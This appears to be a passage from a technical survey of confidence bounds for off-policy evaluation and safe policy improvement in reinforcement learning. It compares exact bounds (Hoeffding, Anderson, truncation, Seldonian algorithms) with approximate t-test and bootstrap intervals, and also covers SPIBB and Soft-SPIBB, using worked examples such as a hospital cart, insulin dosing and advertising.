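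Anderson's bound of 1969 does not depend on b. It uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed and true shares of returns below any given value differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), for all values at once. In the worst case for the mean, the sample overrepresents its highest values by that share. Anderson's bound is therefore the sample average after the evaluator sets that share of the returns, starting from the highest, to zero. This helps when the largest possible returns are enormous but never occur. When the tail is short, it discards good data without any benefit. The cart would need about 21,000 episodes, more than with Hoeffding's inequality. All the episodes also have to come from a single behaviour policy.

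Thomas and colleagues added a theorem based on truncation. Weighted returns are never negative, so capping each one at c cannot raise their true mean. A lower bound on the capped mean is therefore also a lower bound on the policy's value, and the empirical Bernstein inequality can use c in place of b. Lowering the cap shrinks the range term but can also lower the capped mean. On the cart, reducing the cap from 8 to 4 would take about 0.06 off the mean, most of the 0.075 available. The proof requires a cap that does not depend on the data used in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound from the rest. Unlike Anderson's bound, theirs can combine episodes from several behaviour policies.

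They compared the four bounds on a simplified mountain car with 20-step episodes. Brunskill's lecture takes its example from this comparison. The behaviour policy was mediocre, and the evaluation policy was a modified version of it. The average weighted return over 100,000 episodes was 0.191.

| Bound | How the largest possible return b enters | Episodes for a margin of 0.075 on the cart | 95% lower bound on mountain car |
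|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | b/√n | 17,000 | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | b/n | 4,600 | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Not at all | 21,000 | 0.055 |
| Truncation | Not at all; the cap enters as c/n | 4,800 | 0.154 |

(The cart figures assume that the sample mean and variance equal the true ones. The truncation figure uses a cap of 8 and includes the episodes spent on choosing it.)

Both negative entries imply that b was about 1.5 billion, although Thomas and colleagues give it as 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. Either figure equals a per-step ratio of just under 3 raised to the 20th power, for 20 steps. The largest weighted return observed was about 316. With b at 1.5 billion, Hoeffding's bound would need about 10²⁰ episodes to rise above zero, and the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 70 billion.

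The estimate of 0.191 is fragile because it depends heavily on a few episodes. With 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Anderson's bound sets the top 0.43% of the sample, about 430 episodes, to zero. The average then drops to 0.055, so those episodes supplied about 70% of the estimate. The truncation bound worked best with a cap of around 100, which reduces its range term to about 0.009. The rest of the gap between this bound and 0.191 comes from the variance and the value lost above the cap.

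Truncation made the bound usable without any new assumption, but the bound is still conservative. A simulation in Thomas's dissertation drew samples of between 5 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like the distribution of weighted returns. Across a million trials, the Anderson and truncation bounds never exceeded the true mean, although δ = 0.05 allowed them to do so in up to 5% of trials.

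### Two million episodes for an advertising policy

Thomas and colleagues also tested the truncation bound on advertising, using a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. Each simulated visitor sees 20 advertisements in turn. At each step, the policy takes as input 31 numbers that describe the visitor and chooses one of two classes of advertisement. A click gives a reward of 1. Visitors click at only about 0.4% of steps, so most episodes have zero reward.

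The baseline policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new policy about 0.086. Thomas and colleagues knew these values only because they could run each policy in the simulator for a million episodes. From 2 million episodes of the baseline alone, the truncation theorem gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's value, just enough to certify an improvement. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million episodes.

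A certified gain of 0.0005 clicks may not cover the cost of switching, so the researchers collected another 3 million episodes, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million episodes. With all 6 million episodes, the bound supported keeping the new policy (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a slip for 0.081). Strictly, this sequence needs a correction, because the probability that at least one of three bounds on a growing data set is wrong can be as high as 0.15 when each has δ = 0.05.

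The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million episodes with the old policy in less than three weeks. But if clicks occur independently, the empirical Bernstein inequality could certify the same improvement from only about 33,000 episodes of the new policy itself.

A better estimator can make an exact bound tighter. Thomas's dissertation weights each reward only by the action probabilities up to the step where it occurred, since later actions cannot affect it. With this estimator, 100,000 episodes for another pair of advertising policies gave a lower bound of 0.447% on the new policy's click rate, above the 0.432% observed for the baseline.

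### Choosing a candidate before testing it

All of these bounds apply to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data, but a learning algorithm uses the data to choose its policy. A union bound over every candidate policy doesn't help when the algorithm searches over continuous parameters, because there are infinitely many candidates.

The policy-improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues searches freely for a candidate policy on one part of the data and uses the rest to test the selected candidate once. Because the test episodes did not influence the selection, a bound for one fixed policy applies with the full δ.

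A decision is wrong only if the candidate's value is below the floor and its lower bound is at or above the floor. The bound is then false, which happens with probability at most δ.

This proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate, so a poor search does not invalidate the guarantee, but it will propose candidates that fail the test. A good search accounts for a candidate's chance of passing. The policy with the highest estimated value may differ so much from the baseline that its weights are huge and its bound is low, in which case a more modest change has a better chance of passing.

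The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy, not the share of bad policies among those it returns. If a thousand teams all bring candidates that are below the floor, up to 50 of them may pass at δ = 0.05, and every policy that passes will be bad. A team with little faith in its candidates therefore has reason to choose a smaller δ.

Thomas notes in the erratum that the limit of kδ for k rounds of improvement may be pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is 0.64 after twenty rounds at δ = 0.05. But the rounds share data, and nobody had shown that this smaller limit holds.

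### Seldonian algorithms

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) generalised the procedure into a framework named after Hari Seldon, an Isaac Asimov character. The user supplies a failure probability δ and a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. An algorithm is Seldonian if it returns a solution with g above zero with probability at most δ. It may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable.

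The framework moves the work of ensuring safety from the user to the algorithm's designer. A doctor only has to recognise a bad day for a patient, not know which policies produce bad days. Adding a penalty for harm to the reward is not an adequate substitute, because nobody knows in advance how large the penalty should be, and with little data a learning algorithm can return a policy that lowers even the penalized reward.

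The user can also constrain the variance of returns instead of their average. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, derived exact bounds on this variance for a new policy. The variance of the weighted returns is the wrong quantity to use, because it is about 2.2 for the cautious cart, whose actual returns have a variance of 0.11. Chandak and colleagues instead estimate the mean of the squared return and subtract the square of the mean return. Squaring one noisy estimate of the mean would introduce a bias, so they multiply two estimates of the mean from separate halves of the data.

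The main reinforcement-learning experiment in the 2019 paper tested insulin dosing for one simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Each episode was a day with three meals of random size at random times. The policy was a formula for the dose before each meal, with two adjustable parameters. A doctor's initial range for these parameters included some dangerous settings. The algorithm could narrow the range to any of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of the original. It had to keep the probability of increasing the prevalence of low blood sugar to at most 5%.

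Over 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never increased that prevalence. An otherwise similar algorithm without the constraint often did when it had little data. The constrained algorithm began to return new settings frequently after roughly 75 days of data, about when the unconstrained one became reliably safe, and it always returned some after roughly 180 days.

The experiment needed so little data partly because it avoided large weights. The simulated patient used one pair of parameters for a whole day, so each day contributed one probability ratio rather than a product over meals. When parameters are chosen uniformly, the method essentially averages the days whose parameters fell inside the candidate range. With only 27 candidates, Thomas and colleagues used a union bound instead of splitting the data.

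The bounds were also inexact. They came from Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, and the paper calls algorithms that use such bounds "quasi-Seldonian". A rough calculation shows why exact bounds would have been impractical. If all one knows is that blood sugar cannot fall below zero, the measure of low blood sugar could range from 0 to about −7 on any one day, while average scores for different settings within the doctor's range differed by only about 0.1. Detecting a difference of that size for all 27 candidates with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 16,000 days in each quarter of the range, or around 180 years of treatment. The experiment supports abstaining when the evidence is weak, but it does not show that exact bounds are practical for a single patient.

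Later researchers have applied the framework to other problems. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), for example, applies it to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, which developers commonly tune on people's judgements of their answers. Chittepu and colleagues trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then tuned the language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score, plus a generous margin, below a limit. The algorithm returned the tuned model only if it passed a test on held-out prompts.

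In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe by the harm score. If the trials were independent, this result would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. But the trials were resamples of the same data, and because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment did not show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one.

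The guarantee again depends on a t-test. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the scores are normally distributed and then prove that the algorithm meets its constraint. The 2019 paper, which shares an author with theirs, had warned against calling an algorithm Seldonian on the strength of a normality assumption that real problems satisfy only approximately. By that standard, their main algorithm is quasi-Seldonian. They also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality. An exact test looks practical here because the tuned model can itself generate responses to the held-out prompts, so the test needs no importance weights. With the 4,000 test prompts of their larger experiment and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.7% of the harm score's range, provided that range is known.

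*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points to another limit of the framework: a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns, but it cannot regulate a policy that someone else has trained. The test would still work on such a policy, since it does not matter where a candidate came from, but it can only accept or reject the policy and cannot make an unsafe one safer.

### When the answer is "not enough data"

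A rule that protects people by abstaining is of little use if it nearly always abstains. Proponents concede much of this. Thomas and colleagues write that, for some problems, every Seldonian algorithm "might require an impractical amount of data". They also note that an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would be Seldonian.

Defenders of this view mainly reply that abstaining usually does little harm, because the existing policy stays in service. This is reasonable when that policy works tolerably well, as the advertising baseline does, but much weaker in the diabetes experiment, where each month without a change leaves the patient on a range that includes dangerous doses. Defenders also accept that some applications need a decision and have no fallback policy.

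Another reply is that refusing to deploy is often correct. In one case, 0.4% of the episodes supply most of an estimate of 0.191, and a user who saw only the average would have no warning of this. But requiring exact bounds also leads to refusals when the data are good enough. The million gamma trials without an error suggest this, because a bound with the full 5% error rate allowed would have been higher, and more good policies would have passed.

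The most persuasive reply is that researchers can tighten the bounds without weakening the guarantee. On mountain car, a better theorem raised the lower bound from below −5 million to 0.154 on the same episodes. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) tightened the bounds for problems with a single decision. Its method divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, however large one weight may be, but makes it biased. Because the behaviour policy is known, the method can simulate fresh sets of weights to bound both the bias and the random error. On synthetic and real data, its lower bounds were tighter than those of the main competing methods and led to better choices of policy. The paper's proof covers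 only problems in which exactly one action is right in each situation.

Better theorems help most where data are plentiful. A large website can collect a few million episodes in weeks, and a developer can run a language model on thousands of new prompts in an afternoon. One patient produces only 365 episodes a year, and Thomas and colleagues themselves chose the t-test for that case.

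## The view that approximate intervals are good enough

The diabetes experiment used a t-test instead of an exact bound, and many researchers would generally do the same. Jiang and Li write that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) gives up the strict guarantee because exact bounds need more data than fields such as robotics can collect.

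In the gamma simulation, the exact bounds were never wrong, so a user who had accepted an error rate of δ = 0.05 would need extra data for caution they did not ask for. An approximate interval is designed to have an error rate of about δ, but the rate is not guaranteed to stay below δ.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it makes one false but reasonable assumption. They point out that even their exact method assumes the environment does not change. If it does change, treating an average as normally distributed may be a smaller mistake than assuming a fixed environment.

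### Normal and t intervals

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent returns is approximately normal, even if single returns are not, as long as their variance is finite. The evaluator computes the average return and the sample standard deviation s. At δ = 0.05 the lower bound is

value ≥ average return − 1.645 × s/√n.

Student's t-test replaces 1.645 with a slightly larger number (1.73 for 20 episodes) because s is itself an estimate. Both methods also work on importance-weighted returns.

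This formula uses only the returns in the sample, while Hoeffding's also uses the largest possible return, so it needs less data. To certify the cautious cart with a margin of 0.075 from the coin-tossing cart's logs, the normal interval needs about 1,100 episodes, compared with 4,600 for the empirical Bernstein inequality and 17,000 for Hoeffding's inequality.

Statisticians are still developing new approximate intervals. In *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive one for the best long-run reward any policy could earn, and apply it to bike repositioning and AI agents' use of tools.

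### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, treats the sample as a stand-in for the population instead of relying on the normal curve. From n logged episodes, the evaluator draws n at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recomputes the estimate. After repeating this 2,000 times, the evaluator takes the 100th smallest estimate as the 95% lower bound.

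Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa ("bias corrected and accelerated"). It adjusts the percentile based on the share of resampled averages that fall below the original average and on the skew of the data, which it measures by leaving out one episode at a time.

In one experiment, the t-test and BCa were applied to samples of 20 to 2,000 draws from a gamma distribution, with 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while BCa's stayed near 5% throughout. The test was fairly mild because the gamma distribution had a skewness of only 1.4 (a normal distribution has 0). The weighted returns of the three-step cautious cart have a skewness of 2.2, and longer products of ratios can be far more skewed.

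Thomas and colleagues also ran their policy-improvement algorithm with each bound at δ = 0.05. On mountain car, the exact version began finding improvements at 900 episodes, or at 400 when it used cross-validation to keep candidates closer to the initial policy. The BCa version could certify improvements with as few as 50 episodes, and the t-test version needed more than BCa but fewer than the exact version. No version returned a policy below the floor on a small grid or in the advertising simulator, and all had error rates under 0.6% on mountain car.

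Those error rates are stronger evidence for the safety of the whole procedure than for the reliability of the bounds. An error can occur only when a candidate policy is worse than the floor. The floor was the estimated value of the initial policy, which left plenty of room for improvement. If most candidates were well above the floor, even a poor bound would have had few chances to cause an error.

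### Adding a model of the environment

The bootstrap works with any estimate of a policy's value, and a less variable estimate gives a tighter interval. Hanna and colleagues tried two estimates that use a learned model.

In the first method, the evaluator resamples the logged episodes, fits a model of the environment to the resample, simulates the evaluation policy in that model and records its average return. Repeating this with new resamples gives the spread of estimates. The method doesn't use importance weights, so it also works when nobody knows the behaviour policy's probabilities, as with records of doctors' decisions.

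The second builds on Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator, which uses the model's prediction as a starting point and corrects it with data. Working backwards through an episode, the estimate at each state is

model's value of the state + ratio × (reward + estimate for the rest of the episode − model's value of the state and action),

where the ratio compares the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action. (With discounting, γ multiplies the estimate for the rest.) If the model is accurate, the bracket is usually small and a large ratio does less harm. If the model is wrong, the correction still makes the estimate right on average, provided the model came from separate data. Hanna and colleagues bootstrapped a weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights.

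In their mountain car experiment, episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The behaviour policy acted at random, and the evaluation policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. For each sample size, they generated 400 data sets and computed a 95% lower bound from 2,000 resamples of each. Both model-based methods gave bounds close to the true value with less data than bootstrapping importance-weighted returns alone. Their error rates were well below 5%, except with data sets of only two episodes, where every method could exceed 5%. The low error rates came partly from a pessimistic modelling choice. Where the data lacked a state-action pair, the model assumed the car stayed where it was, and each extra step lowered the return by one point.

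*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) used such bounds as a deployment test. In each round, an algorithm trained a mountain-car policy on 20 episodes from a mediocre controller, and a bootstrap bound computed from the other 280 was used to check whether the policy beat that controller. With Double DQN as the learning algorithm, both model-based bounds detected the improvement by the fourth round, on average over 40 runs. The bootstrap of weighted importance sampling never did in ten rounds. But ten rounds at δ = 0.05 give a policy that stays worse than the controller ten chances to pass. Even with exact bounds and fresh test data in each round, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 40%.

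### Bootstrapping fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates value by repeated regression, without simulating episodes. At the last step, the regression predicts the reward from the state and action. One step earlier, it predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state under the evaluation policy. The method repeats this back to the first step, then averages the predictions over the starting states. It does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

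In *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) resample whole episodes, rerun all the regressions and record how far each new estimate lies from the original. The quantiles of these differences give the interval. Resampling single steps, as earlier work had done, ignores the dependence between steps in an episode, and in their test it produced an error distribution of the wrong shape.

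The intervals' coverage provably approaches the stated level as the data grow, if the regression is linear in a set of features. The proof requires that the regression can represent both the true values and the one-step-ahead expected value of any function it can represent. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) describes a bootstrap for a wider class of regressions, including many neural networks.

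Hao and colleagues tested their 90% intervals on a stochastic version of cliff walking, a grid task with a large penalty for stepping off an edge. The intervals were much narrower than exact importance-sampling intervals and nearly as narrow as the true error distribution allows. With 10 episodes, they contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and Hao and colleagues recommend using more than 50.

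A more recent test on the same kind of task makes that threshold look low. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits one model to the logs and uses it to simulate new sets of logs under the behaviour policy. Each simulated set yields a new estimate of the evaluation policy's value. Unlike the episode bootstrap, this method can use fragments of episodes. It did well on a task with two states, two actions and ten steps. From 100 logged episodes, its 95% intervals covered the true value in 93% of trials with an average width of 1.36, compared with 92% and 1.53 for the episode bootstrap. Cliff walking was harder, even though the behaviour policy differed from the evaluation policy only by occasional random moves.

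| Logged episodes | Model-based bootstrap: interval coverage | Average width | Episode bootstrap: interval coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

(Stated level 95%, 100 data sets per entry, from Wang and colleagues' off-policy cliff-walking experiment.)

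The penalty for a fall is 50 points, so an interval 944 points wide is useless for any decision about this task. At 200 episodes, the model-based intervals were no narrower than the others but missed the true value twice as often. These miss rates count errors on both sides, but for a safety floor, only a lower limit above the true value is dangerous.

### Episodes that a model makes up

A generative model can supply extra episodes where logged data are sparse. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) fits such a model to half of the logs and simulates the evaluation policy in it. It then uses the other half to correct the simulated average, by comparing importance-weighted real returns with simulated returns from the same starting states. It swaps the halves, averages the two results, and puts a normal interval around the estimate. When data are scarce, it does not split the logs.

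Their intervals contained the true value in all four domains: a warehouse simulator, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot and hospital records of potassium treatment. But they report only one interval per method in each domain. Four successes in four trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method whose intervals miss the true value up to 53% of the time.

The reductions in width were also modest. For the robot and the hospital records, the intervals were as wide as those from ordinary importance sampling. In the sepsis simulator, the width fell from 1.58 to 1.19, and the interval ran from −1.45 to −0.26 around a true value of −0.56. Hao and colleagues describe that simulator as giving +1 for a discharge and −1 for a life-critical state. If either event ends the episode, no return can be below −1, so the lower limit of −1.45 doesn't rule out any possible value.

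### When the important episodes are missing

Defenders of exact bounds object that neither the t-test nor the bootstrap can account for events missing from the sample. Such events matter with importance weights because a few rare episodes can contribute most of the mean.

Suppose the hospital's logs come from a careful cart that always goes when the corridor is clear but only 2% of the time when it is busy. The hospital wants an upper limit on how often the bold cart, which always goes at once, would hit someone. The true rate is 5%. In the logs, a collision on the first step occurs in 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001 of episodes, or one in 1,000, and has an importance weight of 1/0.02 = 50. All other episodes contribute zero. The estimate is right on average, since 0.001 × 50 = 0.05.

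With 1,000 logged episodes, the chance of having no such collision is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. In that case every weighted cost is 0, the standard deviation is 0, and every bootstrap resample has an average of 0. Both methods give an upper limit of 0, even though the cart hits someone in one episode out of twenty, so their error rate is about 37% rather than the nominal 5%. For the t-test, the error rate is still about 20% at 3,000 episodes and 7% at 10,000.

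An exact bound avoids this because it allows for a weight of 50 whether or not one has occurred. Here the weighted cost is either 0 or 50, so the evaluator can apply Clopper and Pearson's method to the count of collisions. With no collisions in the same 1,000 episodes, the upper limit is 50 × 0.3%, or 15%.

The same mistake makes a lower bound on value too high. If a collision scores −1 and everything else scores 0, the bold cart's true value is −0.05, but the approximate lower bound is 0 in 37% of data sets.

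The direction of the error reverses if a collision scores 0 and every other episode scores 1. The rare large weighted returns now come from successful crossings of a busy corridor, and a sample with too few of them gives an estimate that is too low. If the true value is 0.95, the t-test's lower bound from 1,000 episodes is typically around 0.71, and it exceeds the true value in only about 2% of data sets. So an approximate lower bound tends to err on the safe side when the rare large weighted returns are positive, and on the dangerous side when they are negative.

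Hanna and colleagues had this problem on tasks with negative rewards. Most weights are close to zero, so they pull the estimate towards zero. On mountain car, zero is better than any return the car can earn from a normal start. Their preliminary bounds were overconfident until they scaled the returns to between 0 and 1. Scaling widens the interval, however. For the bold cart, a lower bound of 0.71 on the share of harmless episodes limits collisions only to 29%, about twice the exact limit.

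Weighted importance sampling has a different bias. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return under the behaviour policy. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the evaluation policy's value. If the behaviour policy is better, a lower bound from a small sample can therefore be too high. Hanna and colleagues consider this harmless when testing whether the evaluation policy beats the behaviour policy, because the bound should still stay below the behaviour policy's value. Their argument does not cover a test against a fixed minimum value, which the bound could exceed even when the evaluation policy's value does not.

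### When the model is wrong

More data eventually solve the problem of missing episodes but do not correct a wrong model. Suppose an analyst uses the careful cart's logs to fit a model with one collision rate for every crossing, ignoring whether the corridor was busy. Only about 2% of the recorded crossings were at a busy corridor, so the model's collision rate is about 0.2%. With 10,000 recorded crossings, the bootstrap's upper limit for the bold cart is about 0.3%, but the true rate is 5%. Every resample leads to the same wrong model, and more data only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. If the logged cart had crossed mainly at busy corridors, the model would have overestimated the collision rate of a cart that crosses mainly when the corridor is clear.

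In experiments, approximate intervals have erred in both directions. Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted the wrong kind of regression to a cliff task, and the lower bound settled well below the true value, which was safe but too conservative. In Mandyam and colleagues' sepsis test, a bootstrap that relied on the model alone gave a lower limit of −0.50, above the true value of −0.56. Treating synthetic episodes as real gave a lower limit of −0.002 in the same test, and an interval from 970 to 1,122 for the running robot, whose true value was 1,976.

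Jiang and Li note that such bias is generally hard to quantify from data. Hanna and colleagues derive a limit on it, but this grows with the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound. A doubly robust correction removes the dependence on the model but brings back the importance weights.

### Evidence that would justify an approximate bound

The most direct evidence is the error rate of the lower limit, measured over many simulated data sets with the same number of episodes as the real data, a similar horizon and similar differences between the policies. The number of data sets matters because five errors in 100 are still compatible with a true error rate of 10%. If there are no errors, 59 data sets are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The simulator also has to produce rare harms at a realistic rate, or the test will miss the failures that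 the bold cart illustrates.

An evaluator should also check the average importance weight in the real logs. Its expected value is 1, so an average far below 1 suggests that heavily weighted episodes are missing. An average near 1 is not enough to justify trusting an approximate limit, however. The careful cart's 1,000 episodes include about ten immediate crossings of a busy corridor, enough to bring the average weight close to 1, but there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten ends in a collision. An evaluator who wants to put a limit on harm should therefore count the harmful episodes that contribute most to the estimate. If there are few or none, the evaluator should not trust a limit from a t-test or bootstrap.

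Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring a learned model's prediction error on held-out data, weighted towards the actions the evaluation policy would take. If the model predicts poorly, they regard a bootstrap of importance-weighted, scaled returns as the safest approximate method. They prefer an exact bound when there are enough data for one.

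## The view that the bound should shape the algorithm while its constant is tuned

Some researchers use a bound during learning to decide which policy changes the data can support, rather than using an exact or approximate interval to test a finished policy. The theory supplies a rule, such as more caution for actions with fewer records, and a constant that sets how much caution. That constant is often so large that the algorithm would never change the policy, so these researchers keep the rule and choose the constant by experiment.

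Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) developed such a method, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB needs the logs, the baseline policy that produced them and a threshold N. It fits a model of the environment by counting transitions. If a state-action pair has fewer than N records, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does. The rest of the probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records. The algorithm then re-estimates the values and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

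Laroche and colleagues give an example for a single state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | At least N records? | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on few records, so its probability stays at 0.2. The relaxed variant can lower the probability of an action with few records but not raise it. Unlike SPIBB, the relaxed variant has no safety theorem.

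### The theorem and the samples it requires

The theorem is a safety statement in the baseline form, and the permitted loss is

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2SA × 2ˢ / δ ) ) − estimated improvement.

S is the number of states and also the exponent of 2, A is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible absolute value of a return. The estimated improvement is the difference between the two policies' values in the fitted model.

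The square root is the radius of a confidence set for one pair with N records. Pairs with fewer records do not enter the formula, because the proof treats the copied actions as part of the environment. This requires the baseline to have produced the data, so that the logs reflect the combined effect of the environment and the copied actions. The fitted model's estimate of either policy's value is then off by at most 2V/(1 − γ) times the radius. Comparing two policies doubles this bound, which gives the factor of 4.

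Nobody knows the estimated improvement before collecting the data. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2SA × 2ˢ / δ ).

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, apply this formula to a hypothetical problem with 4 actions, γ = 0.95, returns between −1 and 1, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1. With 100 states, the first factor is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is 78.3. The formula therefore requires about 100 million records for each state-action pair in which the policy may depart from the baseline, or at least 40 billion steps to cover all 400 pairs. Wienhöft and colleagues derive a better formula, but it still requires over 10 million records per pair, which they call infeasible.

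### Thresholds that work in experiments

Laroche and colleagues therefore tune N as a setting of the algorithm, making it large enough for safety but small enough to allow improvement. Their first experiment used a five-by-five grid with four actions and γ = 0.95. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, and reaching the far corner gives a reward of 1. The baseline policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. For a permitted loss of 0.1 at δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 32 million records per state-action pair, but Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20.

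At N = 20, the theorem limits the loss to about 126 minus the estimated improvement. This bound is vacuous because no policy on this grid can be worth less than zero, so none can lose more than 0.4 against the baseline. Laroche and colleagues say that in all their experiments an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues would give a trivial bound, but at these thresholds their own bound is also trivial.

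The policies performed much better than the bound suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes, and computed the true value of every policy each algorithm learned. They reported the average value over all runs and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

Ordinary learning, which takes the best policy in the fitted model without any added caution, beat the baseline on average but did very badly in its worst 1% of runs, sometimes even with very large data sets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log may contain only one or two records of them. If those records turned out well by chance, the fitted model overestimates the action's value and the learned policy relies on it.

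SPIBB's average over the worst 1% of runs was at least as high as the baseline's value, except at low thresholds with only 10 episodes of data. At N = 20 it was safe and still came close to the best possible value on large data sets. The relaxed variant did better than the version with the theorem, both on average and in the worst runs, but did slightly worse when a random policy collected the data. The relaxed variant benefits when rarely chosen actions tend to be bad, which is likely under a competent baseline but not under a random policy.

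Laroche and colleagues also generated random worlds with baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the two SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task with continuous states, they trained a neural network and replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained, a version the theorem does not cover. With thresholds of about 8 or higher, even the average over the worst 10% of runs exceeded the baseline.

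### What happened to the competing guarantees

The competing methods also had guarantees, but these were of little use on the grid. The robust method, which optimises for the worst plausible model, failed its safety test every time, so it would always have returned the baseline. Without the test, its policies were worse than those of ordinary learning. They kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving it towards the goal.

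Laroche and colleagues used the Student's t-test version of the importance-sampling method of Thomas and colleagues. It did best at δ = 0.9, which allows the bound to be false nine times in ten. Its lower bound equals the sample average at δ = 0.5 and lies about 1.28 standard errors above it at δ = 0.9. A "lower bound" above the estimate no longer protects against chance, so δ too had become a tuned setting.

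### The flawed assumption behind Soft-SPIBB

SPIBB treats a pair with N − 1 records very differently from a pair with N. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget ε for each state. Every action has an uncertainty e, which shrinks with the square root of its number of records, and the new policy must satisfy

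sum over actions of e × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε.

For example, if two actions have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5, moving a probability of 0.5 from one to the other counts as 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.3 against the budget. A budget of 0.3 allows this move but no further change.

Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe if, for some κ below 1/γ, the average uncertainty of the next state-action pair is at most κ times that of the current pair. The average is weighted by how likely the baseline is to reach each next pair. This assumption would hold if well-recorded pairs always led to other well-recorded pairs.

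Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, disproved the assumption with a simple counterexample. A starting state has one action, which leads with equal probability to any of n final states, so each final state has about 1/n as many records as the start. Because uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the count, it is about √n times higher after the step. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows uncertainty to grow by a factor of less than 1.06, but with just two final states it grows by about 1.41.

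The problem also occurs outside this example. In the random worlds that Nadjahi and colleagues used, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption at every state-action pair when γ exceeded 0.6. By then, two later works had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe.

Another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues does not need this assumption, but it covers only policies that choose better actions than the baseline according to the baseline's estimated values. Its proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to a model-based estimate, and Scholl and colleagues knew of no way to justify that step. They used averages of recorded returns instead and changed the algorithm to meet the theorem's condition. If the returns for each state-action pair are independent, the loss is then at most εG/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G is the largest absolute return.

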